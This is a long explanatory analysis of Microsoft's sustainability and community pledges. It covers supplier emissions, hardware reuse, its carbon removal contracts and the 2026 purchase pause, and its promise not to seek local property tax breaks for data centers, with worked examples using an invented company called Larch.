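Because chip factories use so much electricity, cleaner power in Asia could reduce Scope 3 emissions more than a better building frame. Microsoft helps suppliers find and buy carbon-free electricity. It also lobbies for clean power in Asia, including in South Korea, where several of its largest chip suppliers operate.

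It is hard to tell what this has achieved, because Microsoft doesn't report how much of its chipmakers' electricity is carbon-free. In its latest report, Microsoft says it "streamlined" access to clean power for smaller suppliers and revised its purchasing policy to "encourage" its buyers to work with suppliers that meet its sustainability criteria.

In one program with a measured result, Microsoft worked with 20 suppliers that make its consumer devices, found 60 ways to save energy, and saved 5 million kilowatt-hours. At the average emission rate of the Asian grids Microsoft uses, that avoids about 2,900 tons of carbon dioxide, or less than 0.02% of its Scope 3 emissions. Microsoft could extend the pilot to server makers, but it would have to be much larger to noticeably reduce the total.

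Microsoft also has less control over its suppliers' electricity than over its own. It can sign a contract for a wind farm itself, but a chipmaker has many other customers and may have few clean power projects to choose from. Large buyers could make clean power a condition of their orders, but while AI companies are competing for scarce chips, refusing to buy from a supplier would make it harder for them to get enough.

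### Reused and recycled hardware

The sustainability report supports Walsh's figure of more than 90% for the reuse and recycling of retired data center hardware, with rates of 90.9% in FY24 and 92% in FY25 against a target of 90%. Smith and Nakagawa wrote in the foreword that Microsoft had achieved 92% "for the second consecutive year", but the report's chart shows that Microsoft met the 90% target in both years and reached 92% only in FY25.

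Reusing hardware is established practice across Microsoft, unlike the timber and concrete projects. The company has seven Circular Centers, where staff sort retired equipment and test parts for reuse. Its internal reuse program supplies spare parts that manufacturers no longer sell, which can keep older servers running longer.

Microsoft's 92% reuse and recycling rate combines two activities with very different climate benefits. Reusing a memory module can avoid making a new one. Recycling it recovers some metal, but not the energy and gases used to make the chip, which account for much of the module's carbon footprint. Microsoft publishes only the combined rate, so a shift from reuse to recycling could reduce the climate benefit without changing the reported figure.

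Even perfect reuse could meet only part of the demand for new equipment. If Larch retires 100 servers, reuses 92 of them and buys 1,000 new ones, its reuse rate is 92%, but it must still count the emissions from making 1,000 servers. Microsoft's figures allow a similar rough calculation. If the equipment it retired in FY25 dated from FY20, making it caused at most 3.4 million tons of emissions, compared with 9.0 million for what Microsoft bought in FY25. Reusing all of it could have replaced little more than a third of the new purchases, and far less in practice, because servers from 2020 can't do the work of new AI systems.

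## Checking how far carbon removal can close the gap

Microsoft will almost certainly miss its Scope 3 target, so becoming carbon negative by 2030 would take far more carbon removal than it planned. It is the world's largest buyer of carbon removal, but most of the removal it has bought hasn't happened yet. In April 2026, its staff reportedly began telling suppliers that it was pausing new purchases.

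### From contract to credit

Suppose Larch wants to remove 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide in 2030. In 2026 it signs a contract with a developer that plans to capture carbon dioxide from a plant that burns wood waste. Signing the contract doesn't remove any carbon dioxide, but like a power purchase agreement, it promises the developer income to borrow against. Larch pays only for the tons delivered.

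Once the plant is storing carbon dioxide underground, an independent verifier checks the measurements and subtracts the emissions the project causes. A registry, which records who owns each credit, issues a credit for each remaining ton and transfers it to Larch. Larch can subtract the ton from its emissions only after retiring the credit, which means marking it as used so that nobody can sell or claim it again.

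Microsoft often signs carbon removal contracts two to five years before a project starts operating, according to its *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026), a list of its contracts since July 2023. The footnotes to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) say it counted credits toward its carbon neutral claim only after they were delivered and retired.

Projects can fail before they deliver the credits Microsoft has contracted. The 2025 fact sheet listed 21.9 million tons of credits contracted in FY24, but by January 2026 the active contracts from that year totaled 21.3 million. Microsoft attributes such differences to terminated contracts and changes in expected output. The loss is only about 3%, but it could grow because many of these projects still have to be built.

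Deep Sky's plant in Innisfail, Alberta, produced North America's first independently certified credits from capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air (Friesen, 2026, *Alberta facility produces first certified carbon removal credits in North America*). Microsoft's contract with Deep Sky is for 5,000 tons over ten years, or about 0.002% of Microsoft's FY25 emissions each year.

### What Microsoft has bought

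The contracts on the January list add up to 78.3 million tons. The table groups them by method.

| Method | Million tons | Share | Durability, as Microsoft rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and restored forests | 29.4 | 38% | Low |
| Burning biomass and storing the carbon | 24.3 | 31% | High |
| Changed forest management | 7.8 | 10% | Low |
| Soil carbon on farms and pastures | 5.5 | 7% | Low |
| Storing organic waste underground | 4.9 | 6% | High |
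| Trees on farms | 3.5 | 5% | Low |
| Biochar | 1.6 | 2% | Medium |
| Direct air capture | 0.8 | 1% | High |
| Binding carbon dioxide in rock | 0.4 | 0.5% | High |

"Low" generally means storage for less than 100 years, "medium" means hundreds of years, up to 1,000, and "high" means thousands. By these ratings, 59% of the tons are low durability and 39% are high.

New forests absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, but they absorb little in their first years, and a fire or a later owner can release the carbon. Some of Microsoft's forestry contracts require storage for 100 years or more. Microsoft still rates them low because the carbon could be released, which is fair.

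Changed forest management means a landowner cuts fewer trees or lets them grow longer. The credits represent how much more carbon the forest holds than it would have under ordinary logging, but nobody can observe what it would have held. If the owner never intended to cut the trees, the credits represent no extra removal, and if loggers cut more trees elsewhere to meet demand, some of the benefit disappears.

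**Burning biomass and storing the carbon** uses plants to take carbon dioxide out of the air. A power station, pulp mill or waste incinerator burns the plant material, captures the carbon dioxide from its chimney and sends it deep underground. The main risks come before storage. The equipment is expensive, the project needs a way to transport the gas, and the climate benefit shrinks if the fuel comes from trees cut down for that purpose. Microsoft's largest contract of this kind is for 6.8 million tons from AtmosClear, a project in the United States.

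**Biochar** is charcoal made by heating plant waste with very little oxygen. It decays much more slowly than the waste would have, but the rate depends on how it is made and where it ends up.

**Direct air capture** uses machines to separate carbon dioxide from ordinary air. Operators can measure how much they capture fairly easily, but carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air, so capturing it takes a lot of energy and money.

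### How much has arrived

Microsoft contracted for another 7.9 million tons between FY21 and FY23, which brings the total to about 86 million if none of those contracts were canceled. The total excludes a framework agreement with Rubicon Carbon for "up to 18 million" tons because Microsoft excludes it from its own subtotals.

Microsoft doesn't publish how much carbon removal has been delivered in total. It applied about 600,000 credits to its emissions in each of FY23 and FY24 to support its claim to be carbon neutral. In February 2025, it stopped buying credits from existing projects for that purpose and also gave up short-term energy certificates. Microsoft has since removed the table of carbon credits from its fact sheet.

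*This Week in CDR* (2025), a newsletter from the market-tracking company CDR.fyi, reported in December that suppliers had delivered just over 1 million of the 42.4 million tons under contract to all buyers for "durable" removal, the longer-lasting kind, which excludes forests and soil. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026), also from CDR.fyi, reported that 90% of deliveries had gone to buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier, a group of companies that buys removal jointly. These figures suggest that Microsoft and Frontier together have received roughly 100,000 tons, although Microsoft alone has contracted for more than 36 million.

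Most of these tons aren't due yet. Brian Marrs, who runs Microsoft's energy and carbon removal work, said in 2025 that "nearly 100 percent" of the purchases announced that fiscal year would arrive between 2030 and 2050, according to Changemakr Asia's *The math behind Microsoft’s plan to pause carbon removal purchases*, a repost of a Trellis article. ESG Dive wrote that Microsoft had "contributed to" more than 45 million tons of removal during FY25, but that is the amount Microsoft contracted for that year, and it expects the projects to deliver it over the next three decades.

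### The sum for 2030

In FY30 Microsoft will have to remove a little over 6 million tons if it just meets its reduction targets, or more than 20 million if emissions stay at their FY25 level.

Dividing the tons in each FY25 contract by its delivery period gives a supply of 3.3 million tons a year while all the contracts are running. The same calculation for every multi-year contract on the January list gives about 6 million tons a year, of which 2.6 million would be high durability. Spreading the 45 million tons contracted in FY25 evenly over 30 years gives only 1.5 million a year, which understates the likely supply in the early 2030s because many contracts are shorter. Microsoft says its contracts for engineered removal often run for 10 to 15 years.

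| Emissions in FY30 | Tons to remove (millions) | Share that 6 million a year would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction targets just met | 6.2 | 97% |
| FY25 level, without emissions from electricity supply | 16.5 | 36% |
| FY25 level | 20.3 | 30% |
| Same percentage growth as in FY20–FY25 | 32.0 | 19% |

The contracts therefore roughly match the emissions that would remain under Microsoft's plan to halve them, but fall far short of its current emissions. Changemakr Asia reports that Microsoft's 2025 sustainability report also showed that the company expected to retire close to 6 million credits in 2030.

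Six million tons is probably too high for FY30. It assumes every project is running at its average rate by July 2029, but new forests start slowly, some plants will open late or never, and a few of the shorter contracts will have ended. Rubicon's framework could add about 1 million tons a year. Microsoft could also save credits that arrive early, or go back to buying from existing projects. Buying many forestry credits in 2030 might be the quickest way to meet the goal on paper.

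Changemakr Asia suggests that Microsoft may have paused purchases because its roughly 70 million contracted credits could last a decade, but also notes that nobody knows how many would arrive in that time. The ten-year estimate also relies on a forecast that emissions will fall by more than half. If emissions stayed at their FY25 level, Microsoft would use up all 86 million tons in just over four years, even if suppliers could deliver them all at once.

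Microsoft may need many of the same credits to keep its promise to remove its past emissions by 2050. Its Scope 1 and 2 emissions from FY20 to FY25 alone total about 47 million tons using location-based Scope 2 figures, or about 5 million using market-based ones. According to the January document, each project serves "one (or more)" of the company's carbon goals, but the document doesn't specify which contracts serve which goals.

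Supply is a bigger obstacle than money. No group of suppliers could deliver 20.3 million tons of durable removal a year today at any price. All buyers' purchases to date are worth $11.9 billion, and Microsoft accounts for 79% of them, according to DT Next's *Nascent market*. Dividing Microsoft's share by its 36 million durable tons gives an average price of very roughly $260 a ton. At that price, removing 20.3 million tons would cost about $5.3 billion a year, less than 3% of the $190 billion Microsoft expects to spend this year.

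### The pause in 2026

The climate news site Heatmap reported on April 10 that Microsoft had begun telling suppliers and partners it was pausing future carbon removal purchases. The next day, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said Microsoft employees had phoned developers, in one case giving financial reasons for the pause. One source said the company might resume buying later, and four developers with existing contracts said they had received no official notice, according to Exame's *Microsoft teria encerrado maior programa de créditos de carbono no mundo* (2026), a Brazilian summary.

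Nakagawa replied that the program had "not ended", but the company wouldn't tell ESG Dive whether it had changed the amount or pace of its buying. On April 14 the company said it had adjusted the pace as part of a "disciplined approach", according to S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026).

These statements are consistent with the reports, since Microsoft could keep its program going by managing existing contracts without signing new ones. Later in April, Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that Microsoft employees had told at least three developers that the company was shelving contracts still under negotiation.

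The news alarmed suppliers because they had so few other large customers. Estimates of Microsoft's share of the 2025 market range from 87%, reported by ESG Dive, to 96%, from the research firm BloombergNEF. ESG Dive put its share in the first quarter of 2026 at 56%. Based on these shares and Rink's market totals, Microsoft bought about 26 million tons of durable carbon removal in 2025 and 1.3 million in the first quarter of 2026. Its buying had probably slowed before the phone calls, though a single large contract can greatly change a quarter's total.

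Developers that already have a Microsoft contract are in the best position. Giana Amador, head of the industry group Carbon Removal Alliance, said the news was not a "death knell", partly because those contracts would shape the market for several years, according to Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026). Developers still looking for a first big customer have less time. Rink found that more than 70% of suppliers seeking finance wanted it within three to six months, and doubts that government policy will replace Microsoft's demand in the next few years. Carbon Direct's *Closing the CDR demand gap* estimates that over 80% of planned high-durability capacity may never be built without more purchase contracts. Carbon Direct advises buyers, so it has an interest in encouraging purchases.

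Microsoft has bought some carbon removal since then. It announced one purchase shortly after the first reports, and in June it agreed to buy nearly 37,000 tons from Alt Carbon in India, according to Servan (2026), in *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*. Alt Carbon spreads crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide. The deal is less than 0.1% of the amount Microsoft contracted in FY25. On August 24, Aker Solutions (2026), a Norwegian engineering company, announced an agreement with Microsoft to help capture and removal projects reach investment decisions. The announcement describes advice and engineering rather than a purchase of credits.

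That same week, Bloomberg reported in its story about Walsh's memo, carried by NDTV Profit, that Microsoft had told partners it would pull back from new carbon deals. Most likely, Microsoft has kept its existing contracts and sharply reduced new ones. Its July sustainability report doesn't help settle this, because the 29 projects it highlights predate the pause.

Other companies are buying more carbon removal, but not yet enough to fill the gap. In June, Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledged nearly $1 billion for future credits (Hale, 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). At $260 a ton, that would buy about 3.8 million tons, an eighth of the durable removal contracted in 2025. In September, Google agreed to its largest removal deal so far, for 1 million tons by 2040 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Google agrees biggest carbon-removal deal yet,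 aims to scale new model*).

The pause also leaves Microsoft less time to contract new projects. It often signs contracts two to five years before a project starts, so even with a two-year lead, a new project would need a contract by about mid-2027 to operate throughout FY30.

### Whether the credits are worth buying

Microsoft and its suppliers argue that early purchases create an industry the world will need. ESG Today's *Microsoft Doubles Carbon Removal Agreements to 45 Million Tonnes in 2025* quotes Phil Goodman, who manages Microsoft's removal portfolio, as saying "you need someone out there to buy the credits" for the business to work. Carbon dioxide buried underground has little other use, so a plant with no buyer for its credits often has no reason to capture it. This is a strong argument that purchases of engineered removal are additional. DT Next reports that hundreds of removal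 companies have started up in recent years and raised more than $5 billion.

Critics object that the promise of removal gives companies an excuse to keep polluting. Microsoft's emissions rose 58% while it was building its removal portfolio, but that doesn't prove the critics right, since the company would probably have built the data centers anyway to meet demand for AI. In principle, a company that had to remove every remaining ton would have a good reason to cut emissions, because each extra ton would add to its bill. That incentive is weak if the company can stop buying removal when budgets tighten.

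The other objection concerns forests. NewClimate Institute (2025), a climate research group, argues that short-lived removal "cannot meaningfully offset fossil fuel emissions". It also points to unreliable tracking, limited land and risks to ecosystems. Suppose Larch emits 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide by burning diesel and buys 1,000 forestry credits to offset it. If the forest burns down in 2060, its carbon returns to the air, where much of the carbon dioxide from the diesel will still be. Forestry programs often hold back some credits as insurance, but enough fires could use up that reserve.

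Microsoft partly agrees, having written in an earlier account of its purchases that low-durability options face "perhaps the greatest qualitative challenges". But it defends them as relatively proven and part of an "all-of-the-above approach". NewClimate Institute says durable removal must grow a thousandfold by 2050. The two therefore agree that much more durable removal is needed and disagree mainly about how much a forestry credit should count.

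Counting only high-durability credits would make a large difference to Microsoft's 2030 goal. Its contracts would then cover about 42% of the removal it needs for the year if it just meets its reduction targets, and about 13% if emissions stay at the FY25 level. Forests can still be worth paying for because they slow warming while they stand and can support wildlife, but they are a poor match for emissions from concrete, steel and gas.

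### Who decides what counts

No law defines "carbon negative", so Microsoft largely decides which credits count. It requires outside verification and publishes quality criteria, but its 2030 goal has no minimum share for durable removal. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, companies report credits separately from their emissions, so the credits won't lower the totals in Microsoft's emissions tables. To check whether Microsoft has met the goal, readers will have to compare those totals with the credits it retires for FY30.

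The Science Based Targets initiative is stricter. Under its original net-zero standard, companies can't count credits toward their reduction targets. To claim net zero, most companies must cut emissions by about 90% and balance the rest with permanent removal. Halving emissions and covering the other half with forestry credits would fall well short of that. In June, Rink expected a second version of the standard within months. But because Microsoft's promise to halve emissions isn't one of the targets the initiative has approved, the company could call itself carbon negative without meeting either version.

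The European Union has adopted methods for certifying removals and is considering a role for permanent removal in its emissions trading system, which makes polluters pay for what they emit. That could give Microsoft's Scandinavian suppliers customers who buy removals to meet legal obligations. California already requires companies to publish details of the voluntary credits they purchase. Microsoft's fact sheet no longer includes the credit table, so those disclosures may become the best public record of how many tons the company has retired.

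## Checking the promise not to seek property tax breaks

Local governments keep many of the records needed to check Microsoft's promise on property tax, while Microsoft itself compiles most of the records behind its climate goals. Councils vote on tax breaks in public, and county offices record what each owner pays. In several places Microsoft has given up tax breaks it had already won, which its promise doesn't require. But the promise doesn't cover state sales tax exemptions, which can be worth more than property tax breaks, or the data centers that Microsoft leases.

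### The plan of January 2026

The tax promise is one of five commitments in Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), the plan that Brad Smith announced on January 13. Microsoft said it would:

- pay enough for electricity that its data centers don't raise other customers' bills;
- minimize its water use and replenish more water than it uses;
- create jobs for local residents;
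- add to the local tax base;
- invest in local AI training and nonprofits.

The plan covers only the United States, though Microsoft said it would follow with similar plans for other countries.

The day before the announcement, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that companies building data centers must "pay their own way" and that his administration had been working with Microsoft, according to Axios' *Microsoft says its data centers won't burden the locals*. The post was about electricity bills and didn't mention property tax. Microsoft had been developing the plan since September, according to a GeekWire story summarized in Slashdot's *Microsoft Pledges Full Power Costs, No Tax Breaks*, so it wasn't a quick response to the president.

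Microsoft had already lost a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of local opposition. Smith told Axios that the project was "dead on arrival". Trellis reported that community objections stopped more than two dozen data center projects across the industry in 2025.

Opposition grew after the announcement. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed from January to March. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI research firm, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026).

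The $130 billion includes delayed projects, which may still go ahead, as well as canceled ones, so it measures disruption rather than lost investment. Data Center Watch's free summary doesn't explain how it decides that opponents, rather than a shortage of power or money, caused a delay, and the company sells the project-by-project data separately. The summary also describes the quarter as "roughly matching" all of 2025, but The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the 2025 total as $156 billion, a fifth more.

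In Indiana, 36 of the 92 counties have a moratorium or ban on data centers, according to Indiana Public Media's *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (2026).

### Reading the tax promise word by word

Microsoft wrote that it "won't ask local municipalities to reduce their local property tax rates" when it buys land or proposes a data center. It said it would instead pay its "full and fair share" of local property taxes.

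Microsoft promised not to ask for lower property tax "rates." A property tax rate is the percentage of a property's value that the owner pays each year, and it normally applies to everyone in the area. A tax break for one company usually reduces the taxable value, not the rate. Read literally, the promise therefore covers only requests for a lower rate, which towns rarely grant. But the phrase "full and fair share" implies a broader promise, and Microsoft has since applied the promise to ordinary tax breaks, so the literal reading is probably too narrow.

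Axios described the promise as not asking for "or accepting" property tax reductions, but Microsoft's text mentions only asking. A town could still offer a tax break without being asked.

The promise refers to "local municipalities," but counties, school boards and development authorities can also affect a tax bill. In Georgia, development authorities approved Microsoft's tax breaks, and the company has treated those breaks as covered. State governments are clearly outside the promise.

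The promise applies "when we buy land or propose a datacenter presence", which limits it to new projects. *Building Community-First Infrastructure*, a later Microsoft handout, shortens the promise and drops that limit, saying only that the company won't ask for lower rates "for datacenters".

Microsoft uses the phrase "build, own, and operate" to describe the data centers in its plan, so the plan excludes those it leases. The data centers Microsoft owns use less than half of its electricity worldwide, so a large part of its computing probably falls outside the promise.

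### The types of tax break

Suppose Larch, the invented hosting company, builds a data center with $1 billion of equipment and $250 million of land and buildings. The local property tax rate is 0.8%, so Larch owes $10 million a year. (Some states tax equipment, which they call personal property, and others tax only land and buildings, or real property.)

The town could grant a **property tax abatement**, an agreement to waive or reduce the tax for some years. A 50% abatement for ten years would save Larch $50 million that would otherwise go to the town and its schools.

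Larch could negotiate with the town to make a **payment in lieu of taxes**, or PILOT, instead of paying normal tax. If it pays $2 million a year in place of the $10 million, it saves $8 million a year. A PILOT doesn't always save the company money, so a reader has to compare it with the full tax bill.

In a **tax increment financing district**, the owner pays the full tax, but the district keeps the revenue from new development and spends it on roads, pipes and other projects nearby. The money doesn't reach the general budget until the district closes. Larch may benefit if the district pays for a road that Larch would otherwise have had to build. Some districts also pay part of the revenue back to the company as an incentive.

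Larch could also appeal its valuation. If it persuades the local authorities that its property is worth $1 billion, not $1.25 billion, its tax falls to $8 million a year. An appeal isn't a special favor, since any owner may appeal and the first valuation may be wrong, but it still reduces what the town receives if it succeeds.

A **sales tax exemption** usually comes from the state. If the state charges 6% sales tax, exempting Larch's $1 billion of equipment costs the state $60 million. If Larch replaces the equipment after five years at the same price, the exemption costs another $60 million.

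| Larch's arrangement | Saving for Larch | Does Microsoft's promise cover this type? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% abatement for ten years | $50 million | Yes, at new sites it owns |
| PILOT of $2 million a year | $8 million a year | Not mentioned, but inconsistent with paying a "full" share |
| Special tax district | None directly | Not mentioned |
| Successful valuation appeal | $2 million a year | Not mentioned |
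| 6% sales tax exemption on $1 billion of equipment | $60 million per purchase | No |
| Abatement for a landlord, if Larch leases | Depends on the rent | No |

Microsoft could therefore keep its promise and still receive large amounts of public support. In a January interview with The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Smith called state sales tax exemptions and similar programs a "smart economic growth strategy". The newspaper reported that Microsoft wasn't seeking to change them.

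The exemptions can be worth more than property tax breaks because data centers replace their equipment so often. According to Fortune (2026), the Tax Foundation, a research group, found that the owner of a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment. An exemption from a 6% tax on $1 billion of those purchases would save the owner $60 million a year. At Larch's property tax rate, a 50% abatement on the same data center would save $20 million a year. Tax rates vary widely, but in this example Microsoft would be giving up the smaller benefit.

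Sales tax exemptions can also reduce local revenue. Ohio's exemption covers both the state and local shares of the tax. Policy Matters Ohio's *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026), written with the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, reports that the exemption cost the state almost $1.6 billion in 2025, more than eleven times the state's original forecast. Adding the local share brings the cost close to $2 billion. Governor Mike DeWine has paused the exemption for new agreements, but companies with existing agreements can keep using it.

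Ohio granted Microsoft a 15-year tax exemption for three sites in Licking County, where the company planned to spend $700 million on buildings and $300 million on machinery, according to WHIZ News' *Microsoft Receives Tax Credit*. At a 6% tax rate, the exemption would save Microsoft $18 million on the machinery alone, not counting replacements.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that exempting servers isn't really a subsidy. States already exempt the machines that manufacturers use to make goods, and they usually don't require investment or jobs in return. On this view, the state shouldn't have been collecting the $60 million in Larch's case. The argument is reasonable for equipment but less convincing for construction materials, which Ohio also exempts. It also doesn't help a state that budgeted for a much lower cost.

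State lawmakers could take away this benefit whatever Microsoft promises. Washington, the company's home state, ended its exemption for replacement servers at existing data centers in July 2026 (Uptime Institute, 2026). This year, 28 of the 38 states with data center tax incentives considered reducing or ending them, according to Bloomberg Tax.

### How to check one project

To find out whether a particular data center gets a tax break, a reader can follow the public records in this order:

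1. Search the agendas and minutes of the city council, county council, school board and any development authority. The word "abatement" may not appear. In Fulton County, Georgia, the development authority calls its deals with Microsoft "bond transactions".
2. Read the development agreement and every amendment. Note which property it exempts, for how long, and what the company pays in return.
3. Compare the assessor's valuation with the tax bill over several years, and look for appeals. If the agreement has ended but the bill hasn't risen, something else is reducing it.
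4. Look up the company in the state's lists of subsidies and sales tax exemptions.

Some of these records are hard to get. The Federation of American Scientists collected ten signed agreements between local governments and data center developers for the guide *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), and filed public records requests for those that were difficult to find. News From The States reported that Good Jobs First found many states don't disclose how much revenue they lose to data center incentives, so a company's absence from a state's list is only weak evidence that it received no incentives.

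#### La Porte, Indiana

Microsoft is building a $1 billion data center in La Porte. Under an agreement from 2024, it would have paid normal tax on the land and buildings but none on the equipment inside. In return, it would have made payments in lieu of taxes (PILOT) of up to $100 million over 40 years, or about $2.5 million a year, to the city's redevelopment commission and schools.

Hometown News Now's *New Deal with Microsoft is a Cash Cow* reports that Microsoft approached the city about a new deal after the January announcement. The city council canceled the old agreement on March 2, according to Citizen Portal's *La Porte council rescinds Microsoft taxpayer agreement* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the meeting. The next day, the redevelopment commission and school board approved a replacement. Microsoft will pay its property taxes in full, and the schools will receive 15% of the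 revenue for 20 years, according to a city press release in WKVI's *Microsoft, Dermody update tax agreement to include historic funding for La Porte* (2026).

Microsoft had already secured the old tax break, so its promise about new requests didn't require this change. The city and schools together will gain in any year when the tax on the equipment exceeds about $2.5 million, which is very likely for a project this size.

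Some of the local estimates look too high. City councilman Tim Franke said Microsoft's taxes could "double or triple" the city's annual budget of $30 million. Indiana generally caps tax on business property at 3% of assessed value, so $1 billion of property would bring in at most about $30 million a year. That would double the budget only if the city received all of it. The taxable value will also fall as the servers age. Tripling the budget would take a much larger data center.

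It is also unclear whether all local services will benefit. Hometown News Now reports that the city will collect 85% of Microsoft's tax bill and the schools the other 15%. That would leave nothing for the county or other public bodies that normally share property tax revenue. The redevelopment commission's role suggests that a special tax district is involved, though the city's press release doesn't mention one. The assessor's and treasurer's records should eventually settle this, but the schools expect their first money only in 2028 and significant amounts from 2029, according to WVPE's *Microsoft to pay full share of property taxes for LaPorte data center* (2026).

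Indiana offers qualifying data centers a state sales tax exemption, which the new agreement with La Porte doesn't affect.

#### Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin

Microsoft's data centers in Mount Pleasant are in a special tax district that the village created in 2017 to prepare land for industry. Under a 2023 agreement, the village pays Microsoft an incentive of up to $5 million a year from the property taxes on the company's data centers. In September 2026 the village announced that Microsoft had decided to "redirect" this money, according to *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, a press release published by Urban Milwaukee.

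The payment will go to a county development organization, which will keep about $100,000 a year and return $4.9 million to the village. The village plans to use that money to lower its tax levy (the total it collects from property owners) and to pay for roads and police and fire vehicles. Microsoft had only just met the conditions for the incentive, so it appears to have given up the money as soon as the payment became due.

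The agreement and the tax district remain in place, however. The Washington Examiner's *Large Wisconsin data center tax breaks make benefits unclear* says the district's revenue is for "Microsoft's use", which exaggerates the company's benefit. The district is also paying off the cost of preparing the land, and the $5 million is only part of what Microsoft pays in tax. But the article is right that tax revenue held in the district doesn't fund schools and other ordinary services. None of the village's announced uses for the $4.9 million involves schools.

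### What has happened to older tax breaks

Microsoft now says it is reviewing its earlier agreements "case-by-case". A spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) in August that the company was working to end its local tax breaks in East Point, Palmetto and Douglasville, near Atlanta. The Palmetto break, from 2020, was worth an estimated $14.6 million over ten years, and the East Point break, from 2021, was worth $17.1 million. Officials didn't publish a figure for Douglasville.

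Microsoft is giving up much less than those totals, because both breaks are partly used and such deals usually give the largest discounts first. Suppose the discount starts at 50% and falls by five percentage points a year. If Microsoft has used six years in Palmetto and five in East Point, it has already received 82% of the savings in Palmetto and 73% in East Point, leaving about $7 million. That fits the newspaper's estimate that Microsoft will probably pay several million dollars more.

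Microsoft's promise doesn't affect the largest known tax break for one of its sites near Atlanta. EdgeConneX is building a campus in Union City where Microsoft leases space, and the project received a $75 million break, more than twice the combined value of the Palmetto and East Point deals. Microsoft can't simply cancel the agreement because it doesn't own the campus. It could require its landlords to pay full property tax as a condition of future leases, but it hasn't promised to.

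Catawba County's *Joint Statement on Microsoft* (2026) says the company will pay tax on the "full value" of its buildings, equipment and infrastructure in North Carolina. That wording is much clearer than Microsoft's own. In June, local officials were still amending their agreements to match it.

Ohio is a harder test of the promise. In October 2024, New Albany approved a 15-year, 100% tax abatement on a $420 million Microsoft data center, according to WOSU's *New Albany City Council approves 15-year tax break* (2024). Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced that it will give up the abatement. In June 2026, its representative told Ohio lawmakers that it wouldn't seek abatements on new projects, while Google, Meta and Amazon defended theirs, according to Hoodline's AI-assisted report *Microsoft Ditches Secret Ohio Data Center Deals, Leaves Big Tech Squirming* (2026).

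That same month, in a leaflet about its economic impact in Licking County, Microsoft (2026) promised "meaningful property tax revenue" for New Albany, Heath and Hebron. It expects to become one of the county's ten largest property taxpayers once the first building at each campus is running. The leaflet doesn't mention the abatement. Both statements could be true even if Microsoft keeps the abatement, because the Heath and Hebron campuses could supply most of the tax. The Hebron agreement included no abatement when Data Center Dynamics reported on it, before the January plan.

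The City of New Albany says abatements help it compete with other states and are never permanent. They usually cover a company's first 10 or 15 years of operation. Microsoft doesn't expect all three Licking County data centers to be running until the end of 2029, so it may still have time to give up the New Albany abatement before using much of it. If it keeps the abatement, residents will have good reason to ask how that fits with paying a "full and fair share".

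Axios' *Iowa gives millions in data center tax breaks* (2025) reports that Microsoft is among the companies that have benefited from the tax breaks in Iowa, and that many of the state's property tax exemptions last more than 20 years. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced any changes there either. Its handout says its data centers in West Des Moines have supported about $182 million in street and utility improvements, but that figure covers public works, so it doesn't show whether the company pays its property taxes in full.

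| Site | Tax break | Latest known position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| La Porte, Indiana | No tax on equipment, with a PILOT of up to $100 million | Replaced with full tax in March |
| Catawba County, North Carolina | Local agreements from before the plan | Under amendment in June |
| East Point, Palmetto and Douglasville, Georgia | $31.7 million for the first two | Microsoft working to end them in August |
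| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Up to $5 million a year | Redirected in September |
| Granger, Indiana | None | No abatement sought |
| New Albany, Ohio | 100% for 15 years | No change announced |
| Iowa sites | Various | No change announced |
| Union City, Georgia (leased) | $75 million | Not affected |

None of these cases shows Microsoft asking for a new local abatement since January. But Microsoft hasn't published a full list of its tax agreements or the results of its review, and cases tend to reach the news when a mayor or the company has something good to announce. A list of every agreement, with its value and expiry date, would make the promise much easier to check.

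Granger also shows why checking for abatements isn't enough. In February, a county council member said Microsoft had agreed not to seek one for its planned campus but was undecided about supporting a special tax district there, according to *Council member* (Parrott, 2026). If the county creates a district, Microsoft could pay all the tax it owes without adding much to the county's general budget for years.

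### Whether tax breaks decide where data centers go

Calling an abatement a cost assumes the company would have come without it. If Larch would have built elsewhere without the town's 50% abatement, granting it gains the town $50 million over ten years. The argument over tax breaks is therefore mainly about how often they change a company's decision.

Research suggests that incentives seldom change companies' choices. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026) cites a 2018 study by the Upjohn Institute, an employment research group, which estimated that 75% to 98% of companies receiving incentives would have made the same choice without them. It also cites University of Georgia research that put the figure at 70% for data centers and Georgia's state incentives.

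Even an abatement that rarely changes a company's decision can pay off if the company stays long enough. With the abatement, Larch would pay the town $150 million over 20 years: $50 million in the first ten and $100 million in the next ten. The town gains all $150 million if the abatement brought Larch there, but loses $50 million if Larch was coming anyway. It breaks even on average if the abatement has a 25% chance of changing Larch's decision, and 25% is the top of the Upjohn range. This calculation leaves out the cost of serving the data center and the falling value of its servers, both of which make the abatement look worse.

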